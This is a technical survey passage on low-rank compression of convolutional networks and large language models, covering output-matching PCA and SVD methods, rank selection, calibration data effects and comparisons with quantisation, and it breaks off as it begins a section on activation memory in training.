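Yes, but how much computation this saves depends on the network. In VGG-16, which consists mostly of 3 × 3 filters, researchers cut the number of multiplications in the convolutions to a quarter and raised the error by about one percentage point. Newer networks have less to remove. In a recent test, halving the operations in ResNet-50 without retraining lowered accuracy by 14 points.

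The idea of compressing a whole network by reconstructing its responses comes largely from *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks*, by Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang who wrote ICE).

### One layer becomes two

To avoid computing the full responses first, we merge the projection with the weights.

Take a layer with d filters of size k × k and c input channels. Let x be the k²c input numbers under the kernel, and W the weight matrix, with one row per filter. The layer computes y = Wx. PCA approximates y by My plus a constant, which becomes the layer's new bias. The matrix M has rank d′, so we can write it as PQ^T, where P and Q each have d rows and d′ columns. Then

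My = P(Q^T W)x

The product Q^T W is the same for every input, so we compute it once. It is a set of d′ new filters, each the same size as the old ones. P turns their d′ outputs back into d channels at each position separately, so it is a 1 × 1 convolution. The next layer still receives d channels, so it needs no changes.

The original layer needs dk²c multiplications per position, and the two new layers need d′k²c + d′d. For a 3 × 3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the original needs 512 × 9 × 512 = 2,359,296. At rank 115, the new filters need 529,920 and the 1 × 1 layer needs 58,880, for a total of 588,800, about a quarter of the original. The replacement needs fewer multiplications than the original at any rank up to 460.

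### How low-rank are the responses?

Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues measured the variance of layer outputs before the ReLU in a version of SPPnet, an ImageNet classifier with seven convolutional layers, using 3,000 training images. In the second layer, 128 of the 256 directions accounted for over 99.9% of the variance. In the seventh, 256 of 512 accounted for over 95%.

These figures are encouraging, but keeping half the directions reduces either layer's computation by a factor of only about 1.8. A fourfold reduction would leave the seventh layer with only about 115 directions, which capture less of its variance.

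The researchers first approximated one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. They measured top-5 error, the share of images for which the true class is not among the network's five highest scores. Doubling a layer's speed raised this error by less than 0.1 percentage points for the second layer and about 0.2 points for each later one. Approximating all the layers together is harder, so they added three refinements to plain PCA.

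### Fitting after the ReLU

The first refinement, mentioned earlier, measures the error after the ReLU instead of before it. Writing r for the ReLU, the aim is to minimise the sum of

‖r(y) − r(My + b)‖²

over the calibration data, with M limited to rank d′. The ReLU and the rank limit are hard to handle together, so the method separates them by giving every response vector y an auxiliary vector z. It then minimises the sum of

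‖r(y) − r(z)‖² + λ‖z − (My + b)‖²

The first term compares z with the true response after the ReLU. The second compares z with the output of the low-rank layer. Starting from the PCA solution, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold every z fixed and find the best M and b. This is a linear regression with a rank limit, which a generalised form of the SVD solves exactly.
2. Hold M and b fixed and update each entry of z on its own. If y′ is the low-rank layer's current value for that entry, the best choice is either min(0, y′) or max(0, (λy′ + r(y)) / (λ + 1)), whichever gives the smaller loss.

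Suppose λ = 1. If a response of −3 is rebuilt as −1, the second step sets the entry of z to −1, so this entry doesn't pull the next fit away from −1. If a response of 3 is rebuilt as 1, the second step sets the entry to 2, which pulls the next fit upwards.

In theory, λ should grow towards infinity, which would make the two problems equivalent. In practice, a large λ stalls the alternating optimization, so the researchers ran 25 rounds with λ = 0.01 and 25 more with λ = 1. The result only approximates the best solution, but it consistently beat plain PCA in single-layer tests. The advantage was clearest in the seventh layer, where the ReLU sets 95% of the responses to zero.

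Theory does not yet account for this finding. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* includes a theorem for layers with a ReLU, but its error bound does not reflect the benefit.

### Keeping errors from building up

Once we approximate one layer, the next layer receives slightly wrong inputs and adds an error of its own. The second refinement processes the layers from first to last and fits each one to correct some of the error it receives. If x is the true input and x̂ the input from the layers already approximated, it minimises the sum of

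‖r(Wx) − r(MWx̂ + b)‖²

The target is the original network's output, but the fit uses the input that the layer will really receive.

For example, suppose a layer has one channel and a weight of 1, and earlier approximations have shrunk its inputs from 10 and 20 to 8 and 16. If we fit the layer using the true inputs, its weight stays at 1, so it outputs 8 and 16 when it runs on the shrunken inputs. If we instead fit it from the shrunken inputs to the true outputs, its weight becomes 1.25 and it outputs 10 and 20. The second method can correct only systematic errors. If both inputs arrived as 15, no weight could give them different outputs.

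With three layers made four times faster, this asymmetric fit reduced the error by more than one point compared with using the true input on both sides. Using the approximated input on both sides was even worse, presumably because the earlier errors become part of the target.

*Theoretical Guarantees* analyses the same asymmetric fit without the ReLU. If the original layer's outputs equal those of an unknown low-rank layer plus random noise, the fit recovers the low-rank outputs with a mean squared error that shrinks to a small remainder as the calibration data grow. This supports the method, but real approximation errors may not behave like random noise.

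### How many directions should each layer keep?

The third refinement is to choose a rank for each layer. In single-layer tests, accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of variance lost. Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that the whole network's accuracy depends on the product of the shares of variance its layers keep, and looked for the ranks that maximise this product within a fixed computing budget.

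Checking every combination of directions would take too long, so they used a greedy method. It starts with all directions in every layer and repeatedly removes the one that loses the least variance per unit of computation saved. Suppose the weakest direction in layer A holds 0.10% of that layer's variance and removing it saves 0.05% of the network's computation. In layer B, both figures are 0.15%. The ratio of variance lost to computation saved is 2 for layer A and 1 for layer B, so the method removes layer B's direction first, even though it holds more variance.

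Choosing the ranks greedily helped only slightly in SPPnet. At a fourfold speed-up, top-5 error rose by 4.20 points with the greedy ranks and by 4.32 points when every layer after the first had the same speed-up. *Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to VGG-16, where the gain was much larger: the greedy ranks reduced the increase in error from 6.38 to 3.84 points. VGG-16's last three convolutional layers each take only 3% of the computation, so compressing them heavily saves little computation. The greedy method kept 214 to 232 directions in each of them instead of 115.

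### What does a fourfold speed-up cost?

The 2014 paper's main result is a fourfold speed-up with only 0.9 points of extra top-5 error. This result depends on two conditions beyond the method described so far.

A second kind of decomposition splits each k × k filter into a k × 1 filter followed by a 1 × k filter. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions* (Jaderberg, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2014) applied this to a network that reads characters in photographs, which then ran 4.5 times faster and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Splitting the filters and reducing the channels exploit different redundancy, so the two methods can be combined. For a fourfold speed-up, each then needs to contribute only a factor of two, which lets the layers keep roughly twice as many directions as with channel reduction alone.

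The other condition is ten-view testing, which combines the network's predictions for ten crops of each image instead of using only the central crop. The table gives top-5 errors for SPPnet at a fourfold theoretical speed-up of its convolutional layers.

| Version | One view | Ten views | Processor time per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 11.1% | 930 ms |
| Split filters only | 18.5% | 15.6% | 278 ms |
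| Fewer channels only | 16.7% | 14.4% | 271 ms |
| Both | 14.1% | 12.0% | 267 ms |

With one view, reducing the channels alone raises the error by 4.2 points, but splitting the filters as well limits the increase to 1.6 points. With both methods and ten views, the error rises by 0.9 points, from 11.1% to 12.0%. All these results are without retraining.

The comparison with split filters alone is somewhat unfair to Jaderberg and colleagues, who also proposed fitting the filters to a layer's responses. Xiangyu Zhang's group could not get this to work reliably on ImageNet, so it fitted the filters to the weights instead.

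These are also error rates, so they don't show how many individual predictions changed.

### Compressing the weights instead

In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) built low-rank approximations from the weights of convolutional layers. They sped up only the first two convolutional layers of an ImageNet network. These two layers took 55% of the network's running time on a CPU.

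Each of the 96 filters in the first layer takes three colour channels as input. The researchers used an SVD to reduce each filter's input to a single mixture of red, green and blue, then grouped the 96 mixtures into a few clusters with a version of k-means that keeps the clusters equal in size. With six clusters, the network first computes six mixtures, then applies each filter to only one of them. In the second layer, they clustered both the input channels and the filters and factorised each resulting block of weights separately.

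Each layer ran 2 to 2.5 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than one point, mostly because the researchers then retrained the layers above. With six colour clusters, the error rose by 16.1 points without retraining and by 0.4 points with it.

The same paper contains an early version of the output-based approach, which counts errors in the weights more or less heavily depending on how the layer's inputs vary over real images. This reduced the increase without retraining from 16.1 to 2.4 points, so most of the increase had come from treating all weight errors as equally important. Kalle and colleagues later used the same weighting.

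### Deeper networks

Errors can build up across more layers in a deeper network. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and a top-5 error of 10.1%. Xiangyu Zhang's group measured how much each method increased that error.

| Method | Threefold speed-up | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split filters, fitted to the weights | 2.3 | 9.7 | 29.7 |
| Both methods, fitted to the responses | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
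| Both methods, then retrained | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The weight-based method's accuracy loss rises steeply, as we would expect if errors accumulate. The response-based method did better on VGG-16 than on the shallower SPPnet, where a fourfold speed-up lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so VGG-16 probably had more redundancy.

To test whether the thinner design alone explains the compressed SPPnet's accuracy, the group trained a network with the same structure from scratch. Its error was 16.9%, compared with 14.1% for the compressed version, so the approximation carries over useful information from the original. But this was a single comparison, and *Convolutional neural networks with low-rank regularization* (2015) reports success in training low-rank networks from scratch. It also gives an exact solution for splitting filters when the aim is to match the weights.

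The compressed VGG-16 was also useful for object detection. A detector built on the version with a fourfold speed-up scored 66.1, compared with 66.9 for one built on the original. But the group trained the detector after compressing the network, so this doesn't show that the compressed features would work unchanged.

Another way to keep more directions is to reduce a layer's input channels as well as its output channels. Tucker-2 decomposition does this by replacing the layer with a 1 × 1 layer, a smaller k × k layer and another 1 × 1 layer. In the example with 512 channels, keeping 205 directions on each side takes 588,145 multiplications, about the same as keeping 115 on the output side alone. *Compression of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Fast and Low Power Mobile Applications* (2015) applied Tucker-2 to whole networks, including VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The paper approximated the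 weights and relied on retraining to recover accuracy.

### The problem with 1 × 1 layers

ResNet-50 and many later networks do much of their computation in 1 × 1 layers. These have no height or width to split, so any speed-up must come from the channels. In SPPnet, restricting the approximation to channels raised the accuracy loss at a fourfold speed-up from 1.6 points to 4.2.

Factorisation does not reduce the number of channels that pass from one layer to the next, so *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (2017) removes whole channels. It borrows the idea of reconstructing feature maps to limit the damage, and made ResNet-50 twice as fast with a 1.4-point loss of accuracy. Combining pruning with factorisation gave a fivefold speed-up with 0.3 points of extra error.

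Reducing the number of multiplications doesn't always speed up a network by the same factor. At a fourfold theoretical speed-up, the compressed VGG-16 ran 3.8 times faster on an ordinary processor but only about three times faster on a graphics processor, because thin layers make it harder to use the graphics processor's full capacity. *Joint Matrix Decomposition for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Compression* (2021) found a smaller speed-up in ResNet-50 than in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which use fewer 1 × 1 layers. Sizeable differences in the number of operations sometimes had little effect on the running time, because much of that time was spent moving data.

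### Compression without retraining in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has returned to matching outputs, often to avoid retraining. In *BALF*, González-Martínez (2025) rescales a layer's inputs so that they have equal energy in every direction, applies a truncated SVD to the correspondingly rescaled weights, and then undoes the scaling. He proves that no approximation of the same rank comes closer to the original outputs.

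Projecting the outputs directly achieves the same minimum, so this is essentially the linear version of the 2014 method without the mean. The inequalities given earlier imply that using the mean as an offset could only lower the error on the calibration data. BALF's advantages are that it also covers layers whose channels form separate groups and chooses ranks to fit a set limit on either operations or weights. It compresses each ImageNet model in under four minutes on a single older graphics card.

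The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's top prediction, so it usually falls more than top-5 accuracy.

| Network | About 20% fewer operations | About 30% fewer operations | About 20% fewer weights | About 30% fewer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −5.5 | −8.5 | −1.7 | −3.2 |
| ResNet-50 | −1.7 | −3.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
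| MobileNetV2 | – | – | −0.6 | −28.1 |

Removing weights reduces accuracy less than removing operations does. Late layers have many channels but few positions, so compressing them saves many weights but relatively few multiplications. Accuracy falls quickly as the cuts get larger. ResNet-50 lost 14 points of accuracy with half its operations removed.

MobileNetV2 is the hardest case. Removing just 2.5% of its operations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Its depthwise layers, in which each filter processes only one channel, already eliminate much of the redundancy. Such a layer has rank 1 for each channel, so this method can't reduce it further.

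González-Martínez also tried updating the input statistics after compressing each layer, and found no significant advantage in small preliminary tests. Updating the statistics alone appears to correspond to using the approximated input on both sides, the version that did worst in 2014, so this finding may not conflict with the 2014 result on accumulated error. The asymmetric fit may still be worth adding.

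Kalle and colleagues get better results than BALF on ResNet-18 with canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which replaces a layer with four thin ones: a 1 × 1 layer, a vertical filter, a horizontal filter and another 1 × 1 layer. When fitted to the outputs, CP removed 52% of the weights and lost 1.9 points of accuracy, while BALF removed 40% and lost 7 points. On ResNet-50, BALF did better than their Tucker-2 version, losing 2.0 points when it removed 30% of the weights, compared with 2.6 points for 28%. A likely reason is that splitting height and width helps with 3 × 3 layers, which make up most of ResNet-18 but not of ResNet-50.

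The method of fitting the decomposition matters as much as its form. At the same compression, ResNet-18's accuracy was 35.2% when Kalle and colleagues fitted the CP components one at a time and 67.9% when they fitted them all together.

They also tried scaling each weight's error by its estimated effect on the network's loss, which is meant to account for later layers being more sensitive to some errors than to others. In a Tucker-2 test on ResNet-18, this gave an accuracy of only 4.2%, compared with 30.2% for matching the weights. The scaling treated every weight separately, so it missed how errors in different weights combine. Kalle and colleagues still regard accounting for the later layers as the natural next step.

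Retraining allows much more compression. Kokhazadeh, Keramidas and Kelefouras (2025), in *Efficient CNN Compression via Multi-method Low Rank Factorization and Feature Map Similarity*, choose each layer's rank by comparing feature maps before and after compression, then retrain the network once. Across 14 convolutional networks and eight datasets, they removed 71% to 78% of the weights in convolutional layers on average, depending on the decomposition, and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. Choosing the best decomposition for each layer raised the reduction to 82.5%. These figures are averages over many tasks and count weights, not operations, so we can't compare them directly with the ImageNet results above.

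A network can also be trained from the start to have low-rank layers. *SLORR* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages low-rank weights during training, then splits each convolution into two using a channel-wise decomposition it describes as standard. For networks that are already trained, *Training-free Acceleration for Blind Compressed Image Restoration via Activation-Calibrated Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) uses activation sizes to guide the factorisation of a network that repairs compressed images. Its calibration data are compressed images, like the inputs it will receive, and such a match can matter. When González-Martínez calibrated BALF on corrupted photographs and tested it on clean ones, mild corruption made little difference, but some kinds of severe corruption substantially reduced accuracy.

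## How do activation statistics guide the compression of language models?

Activation statistics show which directions carry most of a layer's output on real text. Compression methods keep those directions and drop the rest, which works far better than using the weights alone. Harder, Becking and colleagues (2026), in *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, tested both approaches on LLaMA-7B, keeping 80% of the parameters. A truncated SVD of the weights raised perplexity from 5.7 to over 19,000, while matching the layers' outputs raised it to only 7.9.

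Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p_i is the probability it gave to the i-th token that really came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

A perplexity of 5.7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000.

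### Are activations closer to low rank than weights?

In 2023, Hao Yu and Jianxin Wu reported that the weight matrices of large transformers are often not low-rank, but the outputs of the same layers are much closer to being low-rank. *IMPACT* (Chowdhury, Asante and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding. *Lillama* (2024) measures the same pattern independently, and *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports it for more recent language models. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) cites the finding as a reason to compress features.

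The claim is only comparative, and factorisation needs a low rank to save any parameters. A layer in LLaMA-7B with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Replacing it with two thin layers of rank k takes 8,192k weights, which is a saving only if k is below 2,048. Keeping 60% of the parameters means keeping only 1,228 of the 4,096 directions, or 30%.

Text may also make models hard to compress. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) shows that attention matrices are compressible when the inputs are low-rank, but not when they are high-rank, as text and images are. It also describes how nonlinear activations, residual connections and normalisation gradually raise the rank from layer to layer, which would explain why SVD often approximates early layers better than later ones. In the same paper, compressing Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, cut its memory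 use by 81% with no loss of accuracy, a much better result than any reported below for general-purpose language models.

### Keeping the outputs instead of the weights

Let X be the matrix of a layer's inputs, with one row per token, and W its weights, so that the outputs are Y = XW. We want the matrix W_k of rank k that minimises

‖XW − XW_k‖

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Swift-SVD*, prove that the answer has a simple form. Since W_k has rank k, the product XW_k has rank at most k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no such product can be closer to Y than Y's own truncated SVD, which is Y V_k V_k^T, where the columns of V_k are the top k right singular vectors of Y. But Y V_k V_k^T equals X(W V_k V_k^T), so we can reach this minimum by choosing

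W_k = W V_k V_k^T

The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values of Y. Two thin layers with weights WV_k and V_k^T replace the original layer, as in convolutional networks.

For example, suppose the inputs are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and W multiplies the first channel by 1 and the second by 2. The outputs are then (4, 2) and (4, −2), which have a total energy of 40. A rank-1 SVD of W keeps the second channel because its weight is larger, and loses 32 of the 40 units. Qi and colleagues' solution keeps the first channel and loses only 8.

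This is PCA of the layer's outputs without subtracting the mean. Swift-SVD adds up Y^T Y batch by batch and computes its eigenvectors once. Qi and colleagues call this uncentered matrix a covariance matrix. Chowdhury and colleagues do subtract the mean, and fold it into the bias of the second thin layer. As we saw earlier, an offset can't help more than one extra direction would, which is very little for a layer that keeps 1,228 directions.

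### Whitening the inputs

SVD-LLM, a widely used method that Xin Wang and others introduced in 2024, reaches the same solution by rescaling the inputs, as BALF does for convolutional networks. It finds a triangular matrix R for which R^T R = X^T X, using a procedure called the Cholesky decomposition. Then, for any W_k,

‖X(W − W_k)‖ = ‖R(W − W_k)‖

We can therefore truncate the SVD of RW and multiply the result by R⁻¹. This is called whitening because the columns of XR⁻¹ are uncorrelated and have equal energy. The two methods agree because (RW)^T(RW) = W^T X^T X W = Y^T Y, so RW and Y have the same right singular vectors. In the example, R multiplies the channels by √32 and √2, so the squared singular values of RW are again 32 and 8.

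Whitening requires R to be invertible and can lose precision. In a test by Qi and colleagues with random 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, SVD-LLM's error was 1.6% above the theoretical minimum, while Swift-SVD reached the minimum. The two methods performed almost equally on LLaMA-7B compressed to 80% of its parameters, where perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 7.91 for Swift-SVD and a published 7.94 for SVD-LLM.

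An older method, ASVD, scales each input channel separately by its average size. This ignores how channels vary together, so it generally doesn't reach the minimum.

### ESPACE projects the inputs

*ESPACE* (Sakr and Khailany, 2024) approximates the layer's inputs X instead of its outputs. It replaces X with XPP^T, where the k columns of P are orthogonal unit vectors. The output becomes (XP)(P^T W), which again needs only two thin layers.

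The basic version of ESPACE takes P from the leading eigenvectors of X^T X, without subtracting the mean. Because this ignores the weights, it can keep an input direction that they barely use. If W in the example multiplied the second channel by 5, that channel would have 50 units of output energy against 32 for the first, but the basic version would still keep the first. Sakr and Khailany therefore also derive versions of P that take the weights or the model's loss into account. They test six candidates for each layer and use the one with the lowest validation perplexity. At the same rank, projecting the inputs can never give a smaller output error on the calibration data than projecting the outputs.

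ESPACE's advantage comes in retraining, where P stays fixed while all of W remains trainable. The researchers multiply the two together only when training ends. After retraining on 200 billion tokens, Llama2-7B with half its weights had a perplexity of 5.67, up from 5.06, and its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 65.6% to 60.4%.

Some models improved after compression. For example, removing 21% of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter GPT3 model lowered its perplexity from 7.38 to 7.00. Sakr and Khailany suggest that the projection filters out noise, but the extra training may explain the gain. They retrained an uncompressed model as a control only for Llama2-7B. That control reached a perplexity of 5.06, and the model with 21% of its weights removed did no better, at 5.07.

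### Errors from earlier layers

Compressing one layer slightly changes the next layer's inputs, from X to X̂. *AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) addresses this by minimising ‖XW − X̂W_k‖, the asymmetric fit that Xiangyu Zhang's group used for convolutional networks.

The solution takes two steps. Ordinary least squares gives the best weights with no limit on rank:

W* = (X̂^T X̂)⁻¹ X̂^T XW

The remaining error, XW − X̂W*, is perpendicular to anything the inputs X̂ can produce, so no choice of W_k can reduce it. We therefore only need to approximate X̂W* at rank k, which is the problem we already solved, with X̂ and W* in place of X and W.

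Errors can also build up within a transformer block, which contains several linear layers. After compressing all the layers in a block, Sinha and Fleuret therefore refine them together by gradient descent so that the block's output matches the original. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2.

| What the fit matches | 80% kept | 80% kept, refined | 60% kept | 60% kept, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
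| Weights | about 20,000 | 7.35 | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| XW from X | 7.89 | 6.89 | 13.11 | 8.35 |
| X̂W from X̂ | 8.22 | 7.28 | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| XW from X̂ | 7.68 | 7.08 | 12.19 | 8.52 |

Without refinement, the asymmetric fit does best among the fits to outputs and the one that uses X̂ on both sides does worst, as in the convolutional tests. With refinement, the ordinary fit to the original inputs does best, and Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. Refinement matters much more than the choice of fit and greatly improves even the weight-based version, but it is a limited form of retraining.

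### Errors that matter unequally

Output error doesn't account for how sensitive the later layers are to each channel. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply each output channel by a factor that grows with the typical size of the loss gradient for that channel, then apply PCA and undo the scaling. In the example, the two output channels have 32 and 8 units of energy. If squared errors in the second channel counted nine times as much, its weighted energy would be 72, and the method would keep it instead of the first.

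AIR, the method of Harder and colleagues, starts from SVD-LLM's solution and gives each weight an influence score, with scores averaging 1 over the layer. It multiplies each squared error in the whitened weights by one plus twice the score. This weighted problem has no closed-form solution, so AIR updates the directions one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and no update can increase the weighted error. One pass over LLaMA-7B takes about 12 minutes on one GPU, including the time to collect the statistics.

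With 60% of the parameters, AIR lowered SVD-LLM's perplexity from 13.8 to 11.3. Three ways of computing influence scores from the model's output all gave 11.27, while setting every score to 1 gave 13.80. Harder and colleagues conclude that how a method uses the scores matters more than how it computes them. The three results may match less exactly than they appear to, because most of the paper's perplexities fall at steps about 1.6% apart, which suggests rounding.

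The earlier method FWSVD also used gradients but ignored the activations. With 80% of the parameters, its perplexity was about 22,000, even worse than plain SVD's. Kalle and colleagues failed similarly with convolutional networks when they scaled each weight's error separately, so gradients seem to help only when combined with activation statistics.

### How much accuracy is left?

The table shows results for LLaMA-7B, the most common test model. Each cell gives perplexity on WikiText-2, then average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense. All methods keep the same share of parameters in every layer. The figures for plain SVD, SVD-LLM and AIR come from one set of tests by Harder and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced the methods.

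| Method | 80% kept | 60% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 19,438; 33% | 52,839; 32% | 105,082; 32% |
| SVD-LLM | 7.87; 49% | 13.81; 40% | 63.83; 33% |
| Swift-SVD | 7.91; 50% | 13.42; 43% | 64.16; 34% |
| AIR | 7.51; 50% | 11.27; 42% | 42.52; 34% |
| AA-SVD, refined | 6.89; 50% | 8.35; 44% | 13.67; 37% |

The original model has a perplexity of 5.68 and an average accuracy of 57% on the six tasks used for the first four methods. The AA-SVD average includes a seventh, harder task, which lowers the original model's average to 55%.

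Random guessing would score about 32.5% on the six tasks, and most of these models score little better than that when they keep 40% of their parameters. Even when the models keep 80%, scores fall by five to eight points with the four methods that use activations and by about 24 points with plain SVD.

Qi and colleagues report a much larger lead over SVD-LLM with 40% of the parameters, 34% accuracy against 11%. They took the 11% from an earlier paper, and it includes a score of 17% on a task with only two possible answers. Guessing would give 50%, so the earlier paper probably scored the answers differently.

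Newer models seem harder to compress. Compressing LLaMA-3-8B to 60% of its parameters raised its perplexity from about 6 to 13.7 with AA-SVD and to 68 with AIR.

Fewer parameters don't always make a model faster. At the 60% setting, Harder and colleagues cut the time per token to 53% of the original in their standard test, which processed 64 texts at once. With small batches and short texts, the compressed model could take up to 71% longer than the original, because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one.

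### Choosing the rank of each layer

Layers differ in how well they compress and how much the model depends on them. Qi and colleagues found that the more important layers also tend to be closer to low rank, so a method based only on reconstruction error would cut those layers most.

Swift-SVD compares ways of assigning ranks to layers on LLaMA-7B, compressed to 80% of its parameters, by measuring perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages. Equal ranks gave 11.42. Assigning ranks by reconstruction error alone raised perplexity to 16.04, and by importance alone to 14.88. The full method guarantees each layer half of the equal rank and distributes the rest using both measures. It tries 11 ways of balancing them and picks the best on a validation set, which lowered perplexity to 11.15. Most of the improvement over using error alone comes from avoiding very low ranks, since adding the guarantee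 to that version lowered its perplexity from 16.04 to 11.78.

Solgi, Madinei and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM*, set one limit on relative weight error for the whole model and give each layer the smallest rank that meets it. They support this rule with a bound on the change in the model's loss. The bound is the sum of the layers' output errors, each multiplied by a constant for how much later layers can magnify it. The rule is optimal only if these constants are equal, which they assume. With 60% of the parameters, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 13.46 and an accuracy of 43.7% under their method, compared with 14.95 and 41.1% under SVD-LLM.

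Another option is to learn the ranks. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini, 2025) attaches a trainable mask to each layer's singular values and leaves the weights unchanged. Training switches off more and more singular values while keeping the model's hidden activations close to the original ones. If a mask would save almost nothing, that layer is left whole. The paper compares this method with a common search heuristic that tries only ten compression levels and tests each layer separately. With a fifth of Llama-2-13B's parameters removed, the method beat the heuristic by 12% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 3.5% and 4.4% on two other tests.

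### Different ranks for different prompts

Average perplexity can hide serious failures. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, split WikiText-2 into blocks of 2,048 tokens and measured the perplexity of a compressed LLaMA-7B on each. Perplexity rose by a similar amount on most blocks but jumped on a few that the original model predicted without difficulty. The compression had apparently dropped directions that the model needed for those blocks.

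PARSE chooses which directions to use for each prompt. It trains a small linear layer to make the choice, then stores the layer's choices for typical prompts. A new prompt uses the stored choice for the most similar one, which avoids running the extra layer. With 80% of the parameters active, PARSE lowered SVD-LLM's perplexity from 7.94 to 7.43 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 48%. However, the model has to keep every direction that some prompt might need, so PARSE reduces computation more than storage.

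The paper's largest reported gain is from 34% to 44% accuracy with 40% of the parameters active, but the 44% appears to be an arithmetic error. The seven task scores behind it have a mean of 41%.

### Learned scaling

*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia et al., 2026) scales the rows and columns of W, truncates the SVD of the scaled matrix, and then undoes the scaling. It learns the scaling factors by gradient descent to reduce the output error.

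At a given rank, this method can't beat the exact solution on the calibration data, because both minimise the same error. Any advantage must come from something else, such as better generalisation or the choice of ranks. SigmaScale gives sensitive layers higher ranks, and the researchers fine-tune every compressed model afterwards.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SigmaScale had lower perplexity than SVD-LLM when 90% of the parameters were kept (8.95 against 13.31), but higher perplexity when 50% were kept (138.63 against 39.83). Perplexity also did not reliably predict accuracy. With 75% of the parameters kept, an improved version of ASVD had the lowest perplexity, 13.67, but averaged 55% accuracy on five tasks, while SigmaScale had a perplexity of 18.48 and averaged 60%.

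### How the calibration data shape the result

The solution W V_k V_k^T is optimal only for the text that produced X. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of using calibration text that differs from the test text. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 after compression with 256 calibration samples.

| Parameters kept | Calibrated on WikiText-2 | Calibrated on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.86 | 11.33 |
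| 60% | 13.42 | 37.00 |
| 40% | 64.16 | 285.87 |

Changing the calibration text makes more difference than most of the refinements above, but adding more text from the same source hardly helps. Using eight times as much C4 text lowered the perplexity at 60% only from 37.00 to 35.02.

Zhu and colleagues found that the leading directions were important on every dataset they examined, but the importance of the weaker directions, which truncation removes, depended on the dataset. The losses were largest when they calibrated on specialised text, such as mathematics problems.

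Many published results use WikiText-2 for both calibration and testing, which favours the compressed model. In tests by Harder and colleagues, a model compressed with SVD-LLM to 60% of its parameters had 2.4 times the original model's perplexity on WikiText-2 but 7.7 times on C4. Lavrinovics and colleagues expect WikiText to be a poor choice for calibration and used it mainly to allow comparison with earlier work.

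The number of samples matters less, but a small sample can look sufficient when judged by perplexity. Sinha and Fleuret found that perplexity improved little beyond about 64 samples, while task accuracy kept rising well past that point.

### Low rank or lower precision?

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and it can be combined with factorisation. Harder and colleagues started with a model that AIR had reduced to 60% of its parameters, which had already doubled its perplexity. Storing the weights with 8 bits instead of 16 left perplexity at 11.27, and 4 bits raised it only to 11.99. Halving the precision therefore raised perplexity far less than removing 40% of the parameters. The 4-bit version takes about 21% of the original memory. The comparison does not include the unfactorised model at 4 bits, which would need about 25% of the original memory and might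 well be more accurate.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare the two approaches more directly, on versions of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Version | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, all parameters | 6.74 GB | 66.0% |
| 4-bit | 3.37 GB | 39.2% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 3.45 GB | 54.1% |
| 8-bit with IMPACT | 2.40 GB | 59.5% |
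| 8-bit with IMPACT | 1.19 GB | 56.8% |

QLoRA fine-tunes small low-rank additions to a quantised model. IMPACT with 8-bit weights did better than either 4-bit version and used less memory. It takes up 1.19 GB, about 18% of the memory of the full 8-bit model. But the researchers calibrated IMPACT on mathematics problems and fine-tuned the model again after compressing it. AIR, with 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters and no further training, had a perplexity of 472 on general text, so IMPACT's results probably depend on having a single narrow task and retraining for it.

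## Can approximated activations save memory during training?

Storing a low-rank version of the activations has cut activation memory more than tenfold in many tests, often while lowering accuracy by one or two points. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning the last few layers of pretrained convolutional networks. There is much less evidence on training from scratch.

### Why training stores activations

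Training runs a batch of images through the network and measures the loss. Backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, computing a gradient at each layer, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

Take a linear layer with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y = XW, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. Backpropagation computes two things:

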